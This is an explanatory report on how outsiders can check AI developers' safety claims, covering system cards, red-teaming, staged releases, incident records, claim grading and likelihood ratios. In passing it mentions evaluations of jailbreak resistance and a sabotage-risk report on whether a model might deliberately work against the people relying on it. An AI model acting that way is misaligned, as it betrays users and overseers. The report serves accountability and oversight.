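# Auditable traces left by AI safety and deployment processes

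## What outsiders can see of an AI developer's safety work

AI developers do safety work on their models before and after release. They look for dangerous abilities, restrict who can use the model and watch for harm. They also red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave or cause harm in order to find faults before someone else does. Nearly all of this happens inside the company, and the public mostly gets a statement such as "We tested the model, had outside experts red-team it, released it in stages and have a process for incidents."

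That sample declaration is invented, but real ones are similar. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI says in the card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, that Astra resists jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) better than its predecessor. It cites offline tests and a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as evidence.

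The sample claims that the company ran tests, that outside experts attacked the model, that the company widened access in steps, and that it has a procedure for when things go wrong. An outsider starts with no evidence for any of these claims. A company could publish the same sentence about testing whether it spent six months or an afternoon on it. To assess the claims, the outsider needs traces, which are records or observable events that a process leaves behind and that someone outside the developer can examine. Examples include a signed test report and the date a model goes on sale. Traces range in strength from asserted (supported only by the developer's word), through documented and attested, to checkable (any outsider can observe or repeat the thing).

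### From training to incident handling

Training comes first. A program adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it does well on examples, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, so a test result applies to the checkpoint tested and only loosely to the one sold later. Outsiders see almost nothing of training while it runs, apart from what the company chooses to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it hardened its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

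The developer then runs its own tests, usually sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for abilities such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computers. It publishes results from this work in a system card, which anyone can read on release day. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic judges that the model has capabilities relating to known types of chemical and biological weapon but not to novel ones. The card also includes unfavourable results. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent, acting on a computer without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. Outsiders generally cannot see the full transcripts, or any test that the company ran but left out of the card.

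Red-teaming may happen at the same time as internal testing, and the people doing it may be staff, contractors or outside organisations. Its usual trace is a passage in the system card, though sometimes the outside tester also publishes a report. In its public safety summary for Astra, OpenAI states that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming. A reader can learn from that sentence that human red-teamers were involved and which model did better, but not who the red-teamers were, how long they had or which checkpoint they attacked. Anthropic similarly writes in its summary, on whether Claude Opus 5.5 can speed up AI research, that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", but does not name the tester in that line.

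Someone at the company must then decide whether the results allow a release, and with which safeguards. Outsiders see the decision and any reasons the developer publishes, but not the meeting or who objected. They could see more than usual with Astra, because OpenAI's finding, its response and the order of the two were all public. After expert-led testing, OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed its Critical threshold for cyber capability, and it added protections before release, according to Campus Technology.

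Many releases begin with limited access. In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first and then widens access in steps. People outside the group can usually see only that it exists and what it takes to join. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. That restriction alone doesn't show a staged release, because nothing obliges a company to widen access afterwards. To identify a staged release, an outsider needs to know who could use the model on at least two dates and see that access widened between them.

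General access is the easiest step to see, because the model gets a public name, a price and an identifier that programmers type into their code. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technology blog, lists these details for one month's releases, including Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI on 17 November. It also lists Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and is mainly for organisations that pass Anthropic's verification. The dates and prices come from the vendors, but a customer could catch a false one the same day. The list also shows how quickly a system card can go out of date, since by 17 November OpenAI was selling a newer Astra than the one whose tests it had described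 in September.

Once a system is released publicly, outside researchers can also run their own tests. They test the finished product with its safeguards, which may differ from what the developer tested. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) pointed out that system cards often covered the base model, before the further training that makes a model safer for the public, so third parties struggled to reproduce the findings. Newer cards sometimes state which safeguards were off during a test, as Anthropic's does for its agent tests. This helps explain why an outside result might differ, but it does not make the original result easier to reproduce.

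Developers also monitor models after release. OpenAI's account of preparing Astra describes layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that flag dangerous requests or answers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Users can encounter the refusals and classifiers, but the offline work is hardly visible to outsiders unless the company publishes a case or closes someone's account.

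Incident handling is the last step, and outsiders learn about it only if the developer, a victim or a journalist speaks up. Public collections of incidents include the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Shoker and colleagues noted that, as of April 2023, these consisted mainly of journalistic investigations. Participants in their workshop could not agree on which model behaviours should count as incidents. A year without entries in the databases is therefore weak evidence of safety. It could mean that nothing happened, that the company caught everything early, or that nobody outside heard.

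### The traces, and who can reach them

The steps leave five main kinds of trace. The developer releases system cards and release dates to everyone at once. Outside test reports come from third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its practices, though the developer often controls what they may see and publish. An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that a stated fact is true or a stated standard was met, and its value depends on who signed it and what they examined. Incident records are dated accounts of something going wrong. Anyone can write them, and those not written by developers are often more useful.

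Outsiders differ in how much of this they can use. A journalist has the public documents, an ordinary account on the product and any sources willing to talk. A customer has the product and a contract, and a large customer can require the developer to answer its questions before it signs. A regulator may be able to demand internal records, but only where a statute grants that power and only from companies within its jurisdiction. Third-party evaluators can get the closest access to the model before release, usually on terms the developer has agreed to.

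A rival government can read every system card, can perhaps buy access to the models like any customer, and may have intelligence services. But it has no legal power over a foreign developer, and it has more reason than anyone else to suspect that the published account is for show.

### Why states care

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to reduce mistrust, for instance by sharing information or giving notice, without a binding limit on arms. During the Cold War, states that distrusted each other made their behaviour more predictable by setting up hotlines for nuclear crises, reporting weapon transfers and inviting foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe required its members to exchange data on troop movements. Shoker and colleagues' proceedings of a 2023 workshop,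 run by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, list system cards, incident sharing and joint red-teaming among such measures for AI.

Arms-control inspectors can count troops and missiles, but they cannot count AI capability. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) examined which inputs to AI they could measure instead. Computing chips looked promising because each performs a finite, known number of operations per second, and factories make them from physical materials that inspectors can count and track. Ideas, data, code and models looked unworkable as measures because people can copy them at almost no cost. Even a perfect count of chips would not show what the models trained on them can do, or whether anyone tested them.

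So a state that wants to reassure a rival may declare how its developers work. The United States and China have started to do something like this. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Those are two of the four claims in the sample declaration, but at the level of governments. Ten days later, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).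 That promise concerns what happens inside command centres, where foreign observers have nothing to count.

Shoker and colleagues give some reasons to think a declaration can be useful even if nobody can check it. Confidence-building measures are often voluntary and easy to change or drop, so states that would refuse a treaty may still agree to them, and small steps can grow into formal rules. But the same proceedings report that in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a call from the US defence secretary on a working hotline. Shoker and colleagues also warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. This seems the stronger consideration, because a rival that hears "our companies test before release" learns something only if a false claim would have risked exposure, which requires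 that some part of the claim can be checked.

Private companies build most AI models, so a government that vouches for their testing is often passing on what the companies told it, a complication that did not arise with missiles. States are also reluctant to reveal capabilities. Shoker and colleagues argued in 2023 that laboratories could share their safety research while withholding their performance research, since the two are separate pursuits. That separation now looks less clear, at least for cyber capability. PYMNTS reports that, according to its developer, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, a test result that also indicates the country's offensive potential.

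### Where the question comes from

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims", a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues, examines how developers could prove such things. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published principles of responsible conduct, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of comparing them with what the organisations did. The paper points out that airline passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its PR campaigns about safety.

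"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements that can be tested with evidence and arguments. It considers what different people might need to verify. A user might want to confirm that a translation system protects privacy before giving it sensitive documents. A regulator might need to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. Academics might want to study large systems without industry's computing budget, and a developer might want to know whether its competitors are cutting corners.

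Brundage and colleagues sorted the mechanisms that could help into three groups:

- Institutions: audits by third parties, red-team exercises, rewards for people who report bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
- Software: audit trails that record how a system was built and used, interpretability research into why a model behaves as it does, and machine learning methods that protect privacy.
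- Hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses, and computing power for academics, so that they can test what industry claims.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) acknowledges that not every important claim can be verified and that there were not yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. OpenAI, where several of its authors worked, said on publishing the paper that it would look to adopt several of the proposed mechanisms.

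The paper is now dated, but the sample declaration still draws heavily on its institutional group, including red-teaming and incidents. The paper's successor, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), covers audits, which the sample omits. It reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

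## Sorting safety claims by what evidence could confirm them

The claim "We tested the model" is too vague to check. It omits who ran the tests, which checkpoint they used, when they ran them and what they found, so almost no later evidence could prove it false. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make falsifiable statements. Until developers do, outsiders have to rewrite published claims in falsifiable form before looking for evidence.

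### Turning a statement into a claim

A claim that someone could check has an actor, an act, an object, a date and a result. In an invented example, "We tested the model" might become "Between 2 and 13 March, Company A's safety team sent 200 harmful requests to checkpoint M-0302, which refused 188 of them." The second version would be false if the team had used an earlier checkpoint, run the test in April after the launch, or counted only 150 refusals. If the company hasn't supplied one of the five parts, an outsider checking the claim leaves it blank instead of guessing, and asks the company about it.

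The outsider then asks what would exist if the claim were true, and who could see it. Company A's test would leave a list of requests, 200 answers, a scoring rule, a timestamped log, and staff who remember running it. A customer can see none of this unless Company A publishes it. An evaluator under contract may see the answers, and a regulator with the right powers could demand the log. A request for the log is harder to evade than a question about whether the testing was thorough, because a company that ran the test already has the log.

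Often the evidence for a claim must exist, but nobody outside has seen it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined claims about models that engineers had shrunk to run more cheaply, usually that the small version performs as well as the original. Measuring this produces a file showing which test questions each version got right. Of 16 eligible sources, none had released that file for the tasks its claim covered, and three had released files for other tasks only. The claims may all be true, but outsiders cannot check them directly.

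Of the five parts, the object probably needs the most care. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A developer might claim that a model can't help anyone make a weapon after testing only whether it passes a multiple-choice biology exam. The test could be well run and honestly reported but still measure something other than what the developer claimed. Stanford HAI wrote the brief for claims about what models can do, but notes that the method can also be used for claims about risk.

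Many safety statements mix a measurement with a judgement. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive claims, such as a score on a test, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough to release. An outsider should split a mixed statement into these two kinds of claim. Someone could confirm the score, but "safe enough" depends on a threshold, so the outsider looks for the threshold, the date the developer set it, and the result the developer compared with it. OpenAI's finding that Astra had crossed the company's Critical level for cyber capability is easier to assess than most such judgements because OpenAI had named the level beforehand.

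Vishwarupe and colleagues also list what a reader would need to evaluate common types of claim. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the reader would need the prompts, the judging method, the scoring rules and a version identifier. Developers typically withhold the prompts. For a red team's finding of no dangerous "uplift" (extra help towards, say, a biological weapon), the reader would need the test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the test set. Developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. For a claim that a model poses low risk to critical infrastructure, the reader would need the scope, the method, the scoring criteria and the qualifications of the people who judged the results. Usually the method is vague and the testers all work for the developer.

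More broadly, they object that the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They rate ordinary machine-learning results as highly reproducible, because researchers release code and test sets, but they put the reproducibility of a model card's conclusions about systemic risk close to zero. These ratings are partly their own judgement. Some of the secrecy is also justified, since nobody should publish a working test of weapons knowledge with its answers. But they argue that a developer who cannot show the evidence even in confidence should make a weaker claim. For instance, the developer could mention the test as context but not rely on it to justify a release.

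Reporting standards are meant to get developers to supply missing information themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, covers what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results fed into decisions. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) writes that such documents don't verify that a model is safe, but are valuable because they make particular safety claims open to inspection.

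### The four grades

Once a claim has its five parts, the outsider can grade it by the evidence behind it.

An asserted claim rests only on the developer's word, though it may well be true. A documented claim also comes from the developer, but it appears in a dated document with enough detail that someone could discover a mistake or a lie, for example an employee who knows the dates are wrong. Most numbers in system cards are documented claims. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to reading AI test results, warns officials that a company's own score on a safety benchmark is "a claim, not an audited fact."

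A claim is attested when an outsider has confirmed it after seeing evidence that the public cannot see. This grade covers everyone from an evaluator who spent an hour with a slide deck to one who read every transcript, which is why auditors state a level of assurance.

A claim is checkable if anyone can observe or repeat what it describes. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did not need developers' permission to compare their reported scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. The comparison covered models released between 2023 and 2025, and Epoch's runs were large enough to keep the standard error at around 2 to 3%.

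The Association for Computing Machinery has used a similar scheme for years. It awards badges to research papers based on whether their materials are available, whether reviewers have examined those materials and whether someone has validated the results. Authors can show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it.

The table takes the four claims in the sample declaration through the grades. All the details are invented.

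| Claim | Asserted | Documented | Attested | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "We tested the model." | Company A's system card gives the dates, the checkpoint, the 200 requests sent and the 188 refusals. | An evaluator who read the answers and the log signs a statement confirming those details. | The requests and scoring rule are public and M-0302 is on sale, so a customer can rerun the test. |
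| Red-teaming | "Outside experts red-teamed it." | The card names the organisation, the checkpoint, the dates and the hours worked. | The organisation publishes its own report on what it attacked, when, and what it could not reach. | The organisation's report appeared on its own website on 25 March, a week before the first release. |
| Staged release | "We released it in stages." | A post on 1 April opens access to 40 security firms, and a post on 1 May opens it to all customers. | An auditor who saw the access records confirms who had accounts on each date. | An ordinary customer tries to buy access on 10 April and fails, then succeeds on 2 May. |
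| Incidents | "We have a process for incidents." | Company A publishes a procedure with a 72-hour deadline for telling customers, and a dated account of one case. | An auditor who read the incident log confirms that staff met the deadline in nine of ten cases. | A customer publishes the date of a fault and the date on which Company A's warning arrived. |

The checkable version of a claim is narrower than the original. A customer who reruns the test in May can confirm that M-0302 refuses about 94% of the requests, but not that Company A ran the same test in March. In the red-teaming row, any outsider can confirm when the report appeared, but the quality of the work stays at the attested grade. It helps to grade the parts of a claim separately, because a single sentence in a system card can have a checkable result, a documented date and an unnamed actor.

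### How many published claims pass

Two studies from 2026 tried to count how many of developers' published claims can be verified. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and asked whether a reader could validate each one from the information released alongside it. He scored the claims with a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of them, about 13, were directly verifiable.

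Chaudhury found three main causes of failure. Some claims had ambiguous wording, which becomes clear when they are rewritten. For example, "more robust" doesn't state a result until someone specifies the comparison and the measure. Other claims came with an incomplete protocol, so readers could not tell how the developer had run the test. For the rest, outsiders had no access to the relevant context of the evaluation. A developer can fix the wording and the protocol by writing more carefully, but that may not solve the access problem, because the missing piece may be a private test set or an unreleased checkpoint. In that case, the best available grade is "attested".

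Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* uses a larger and more mixed sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that puts many models through the same tests. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale from unsubstantiated to well supported. The scale is aligned with the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose AI principles many governments have endorsed. Over the whole sample, 38.1% of claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support than the rest, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

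The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether a reader could verify a claim, and Mahule asked how well the evidence supported it. A score with a full results table and a citation might count as well supported but still be impossible to verify if the prompts are private. The documents also differ. HELM's reports come from a third party that exists to test models, while Chaudhury looked at what model creators publish about their own work.

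The figures are also less exact than they look. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share, which he found by resampling his own data. A similar calculation for 13 claims out of 61 gives roughly 13% to 33%, but this understates the uncertainty because it treats the 61 as a random draw from everything that developers publish. Neither range accounts for disagreement over how to score a claim, which can be considerable, as the auditor's notes in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) show. The hardest case was a paper that described its test settings well enough to pass the written rule but omitted the evaluation dates and other details the rule asked for.

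Other counts also suggest that the typical safety claim is only mentioned to outsiders, with several of its five parts missing. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) checked 38 documents for eight details of how developers and researchers had run their tests, and found 11% of the entries fully reported and 60% absent. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics. Many mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in depth.

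### How far a trace should move belief

The grades put evidence in order, but they don't tell an outsider how much more to believe after seeing a particular trace. For that it helps to compare two probabilities: the chance of seeing the trace if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio:

P(trace if the claim is true) / P(trace if the claim is false)

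To use the ratio, the outsider writes their starting belief as odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. A ratio of 3 changes those odds to 3 to 1, which is a belief of 3/(3+1), or 75%. If the ratio is 1, the trace is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the belief should not change.

Suppose the claim is that Company A did serious tests for dangerous capabilities before it released M, and that the outsider starts at even odds. All probabilities here are invented. A company that did the work would almost certainly publish a system card (0.95), but a company that did very little might publish one too (0.5), because cards are expected and take little effort to write. An outside report that names the checkpoint and the dates is less likely to exist even if the company did the work (0.6), since some evaluators work under confidentiality and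 some companies never invite any. But if the tests never took place, such a report would require an evaluator who was fooled or who lied (0.03).

| What the outsider sees | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | about 66% |
| No system card | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | about 9% |
| Outside report with checkpoint and dates | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | about 95% |
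| No outside report | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.41 | about 29% |

Publishing a card is weak evidence that Company A did the tests, but not publishing one is strong evidence that it didn't, because nearly every company that has done them will publish a card. A report is strong evidence, but its absence is fairly weak evidence, since 40% of honest companies wouldn't have one either. A missing trace is therefore stronger evidence when the trace is more common among companies that did the work. In a country where developers seldom publish safety results, 0.95 would be far too high a probability that a company publishes a card after doing the tests, and a missing card would count for less.

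An outsider who finds a card but no report can multiply the two ratios, 1.9 and 0.41, to get a belief of about 44%, slightly below the starting point. This is valid only if the two traces are independent once we know whether the claim is true, and often they aren't. For example, if the card merely summarises the outside report, finding both adds almost nothing to finding the report alone.

The starting probability also matters. A rival government that gave the claim only a 10% chance would raise that to about 17% after the card, so the card would be of little use to it. The outside report would raise it to about 69%.

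The result depends mostly on the second probability, the chance of seeing the trace if the claim is false, which is also the hardest to estimate. If the chance of a misleading outside report is 0.1 instead of 0.03, the ratio falls from 20 to 6 and the belief from 95% to about 86%. A trace is therefore stronger evidence if it would have been hard to produce without doing the work.

A spot check is less informative when the document is longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) tested this by adding true claims to documents while holding fixed the number of false claims and the number of claims a checker had time to examine. As the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, they passed the check more often, and passing gave less reason for confidence. If a document has one false claim and a reader checks five claims at random, the reader misses the false one half the time when there are 10 claims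 and about 94% of the time when there are 80. Since a document with no false claims always passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 2 to about 1.07. A reader of a long system card does better to check the few claims on which the release decision depended than to pick claims at random.

### The paperwork objection

One worry is that if outsiders grade developers on their traces, they reward them for producing documents. Developers will learn to produce more, which may take effort away from safety work.

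Some evidence suggests that scores based on the public record can mislead. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest score at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to take to steal the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because these are the companies' most valuable files, several of the 11 probably do protect them but haven't disclosed it, so their zeros would reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of protection.

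Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the objection in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They identify three fallacies in laws that make developers disclose their training data, such as California's AB 2013.

One kind of gap, called a specification gap, opens when a law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. For example, AB 2013 makes developers disclose whether a dataset includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether their own data is included would need to query the dataset, and no current policy requires that access.

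There is also an enforcement gap, where nobody checks whether the disclosures are accurate. Much of this legislation is modeled on food nutrition labels, which American agencies have policed poorly, as Shen and colleagues point out. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found from random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

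The impact gap occurs when accurate information leads to no improvement. After a rule on labelling sesame as an allergen, more food companies reported sesame as an ingredient, since they were unlikely to be punished for over-reporting. Shen and colleagues expect AI developers to get around rules in similar ways, such as by listing thousands of data sources in no useful order.

Safety claims seem open to three kinds of failure. A system card could report many test results but none on the risk that matters. It could report the right tests but give numbers that nobody outside the developer can confirm. Or it could be accurate in every detail and have no influence on the decision to release the model.

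Something similar has happened in forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) studied audits of software that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Under the relevant standard, laboratories are supposed to keep their results so that third parties can examine them. Yet the audit reports described the test samples vaguely and often left out the data that a third party would need. One report gave only the claim that all the comparisons had come out as expected.

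Shen and colleagues reply that disclosure should be better designed. They recommend that each rule have one clear goal and a standard format, and that lawmakers put a single, adequately funded agency in charge of enforcing it, with penalties in proportion to the offence. They also want rules written for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret complex documents for everyone else. The DNA case supports them up to a point, because the standard was partly at fault. Its wording was not mandatory, and it did not specify which details a laboratory must record.

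Another reply is based on the likelihood ratio. Paperwork that any company can produce has a ratio near 1, so an outsider who uses the method gives almost no credit for it. A company gains by producing traces that would be hard to fake, and the easiest way to produce most of them is to do the work they record. This doesn't help with the zeros for weight security, where a good company may have sound reasons to keep quiet, and producing traces still takes staff time.

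Legal risk can also give a developer's own documents some value as evidence. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that every transparency report and incident disclosure under the new American state laws may be compared with what they tell investors, customers and the public, and that discrepancies could lead to litigation. This makes it riskier to publish a false documented claim, which lowers the second probability in the ratio.

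It also gives companies a reason to write less. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer who discloses its training data honestly may invite copyright and privacy suits, and may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through a law that caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the AI Act's transparency rules.

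## Checking testing claims in system cards

A false statement in a system card can get a developer into trouble only if someone notices it. An outsider can do much of the checking with the card, an ordinary account on the product and saved copies of the web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is useful for practice because it is long and detailed, and OpenAI has revised it on three dates since publishing it on 3 September.

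### Comparing the dates

The outsider starts by comparing the card's publication date with the date customers could first use the model. For Astra the two match, since OpenAI dated the card 3 September and announced the release in its opening section. But a developer can put any date on a document, so a copy that somebody else saved at the time is better evidence. Public web archives and some trackers keep such copies. ConductAtlas (2026), for instance, stores versions of the card for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 with the minute of capture and a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the text.

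Companies sometimes publish part of a model's safety documentation after releasing the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 but did not publish its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses whether the model might deliberately work against the people relying on it, until 10 February. The report has a section on alignment findings from before deployment, so Anthropic had done at least some of the work before the release, but customers could not yet read it. Anthropic later added links to the report in the system card but did not use the changelog to explain the delay.

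A document can also be missing because the developer decided it wasn't needed. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. Anthropic reasoned that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, a more capable model it had already assessed. An outsider who wants the evidence on Opus 4.8 therefore has to read the report on Mythos Preview and judge whether the two models are similar enough for its findings to apply.

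A missing result is much weaker evidence that a developer didn't test its model if developers seldom publish results, since it may well have tested in private. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of developers who test a model publish a result, and so do 1% of those who don't test. An outsider who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer tested, and then finds no result, should lower that estimate only to about 49%.

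### Matching the model tested to the model sold

OpenAI uses the name Astra for several versions of the model. It ran most of its safety tests on the model alone, without the product's classifiers and monitors. For some biology tests it also used a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attacks, had a checkpoint with safeguards switched on, which is probably the closest of these to what customers get.

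The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. If it measures how often the model does something harmful, leaving the safeguards off will usually make the product look worse than it is. If it measures a dangerous ability, leaving refusals on will make the model look less capable than it is. It helps to note beside each result which version produced it and whether the result is probably too high or too low.

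Comparisons with older models have the same problem. OpenAI warns that the scores it reports for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, can have different scores in its own card and Astra's without either being wrong.

Developers also sell model variants that share a system card. Anthropic covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in one document although their safeguards differ, so a refusal rate for one is weak evidence about the other. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it judges that the difference could affect the risks or the safeguards.

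Safeguards can change after a system card comes out. Anthropic later updated the Claude Fable 5 card to say that certain concerns about the model's welfare applied to an earlier version of its safeguards.

### Reading a single result

For each test, the outsider then looks for the details needed to interpret the result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, gives a minimum list: the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and other limits, and any conflict of interest. The list works equally well as a checklist for reading someone else's card.

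The number of attempts can greatly change a test result. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long exercises in attacking computer systems. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A system card needs both figures. The first alone would make Astra look like a very reliable attacker, and the second alone would make it seem to fail often, even though an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success.

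The way refusals are scored can also change a result. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could bear on biological weapons. Astra got 63% right, which is below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct, to get an upper bound on what the model might know, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline.

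SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the count. On OpenAI's figures for a virology test, Astra scores 56% if refusals count as wrong and 63% if they count as right. Leaving them out would give about 60%. An outsider who finds two scores for the same test should check how refusals were counted in each before suspecting dishonesty.

Uncertainty is the blank that outsiders can most often fill in for themselves. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

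(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 83 right answers out of 100, the formula gives a range of 74% to 89%, as in ISED's example. A second model that scored 87 might be no better. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test, not for bad questions, careless grading or a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Rerunning what can be rerun

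The cheapest rerun is of the developer's arithmetic. OpenAI reports Astra's score on HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well a model helps clinicians, after an adjustment that penalises long answers:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (average length in characters − 2,000) / 500

Calculating Astra's score from its raw score of 68.2 and average answer length of 3,185 characters gives 64.7, which matches the card. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol also matches the reported figure. These checks show only that the figures are consistent with each other, but they often catch copying errors and altered numbers.

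Next, the outsider can buy access to the model and run the public test. For a fair comparison, they need to use the same grading method and reasoning setting as the developer, since a model that reasons for longer usually scores higher. They also need to decide in advance how large a gap would contradict the published score. If the published score is 87 out of 100, a rerun that scores 83 doesn't refute it, but one that scores 60 needs explaining.

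This works badly for dangerous abilities because the product has safeguards to stop customers from drawing them out, so a low cyber score on the public version is almost no evidence of the score in the card. Public tests also have the weakness that their questions can end up in the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known software flaws, and OpenAI says the score may be inflated because the model had seen the flaws before. OpenAI then built a private version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. That version is probably the better measurement, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat it. As a compromise, ISED recommends that evaluators publish some of the questions and keep the rest private, and suggests that impartial third parties hold the private part.

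### Comparing versions

Developers edit system cards after publication and often list the changes in a changelog. An outsider can check that list by comparing a saved copy of the first version with the current one, using a program that shows every line added or removed. Any difference missing from the changelog is an unannounced edit. The outsider has to compare charts by eye, because a text comparison doesn't cover numbers inside images.

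Most differences are trivial. ConductAtlas found a change to the GPT-5.5 card between 7 and 9 September 2026, and it turned out to be the list of related publications beside the card, with no sentence added or removed. The announced revisions are more interesting:

| Card | Revision | Change | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | New account of which data from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, went into training | The first version had reported it incorrectly |
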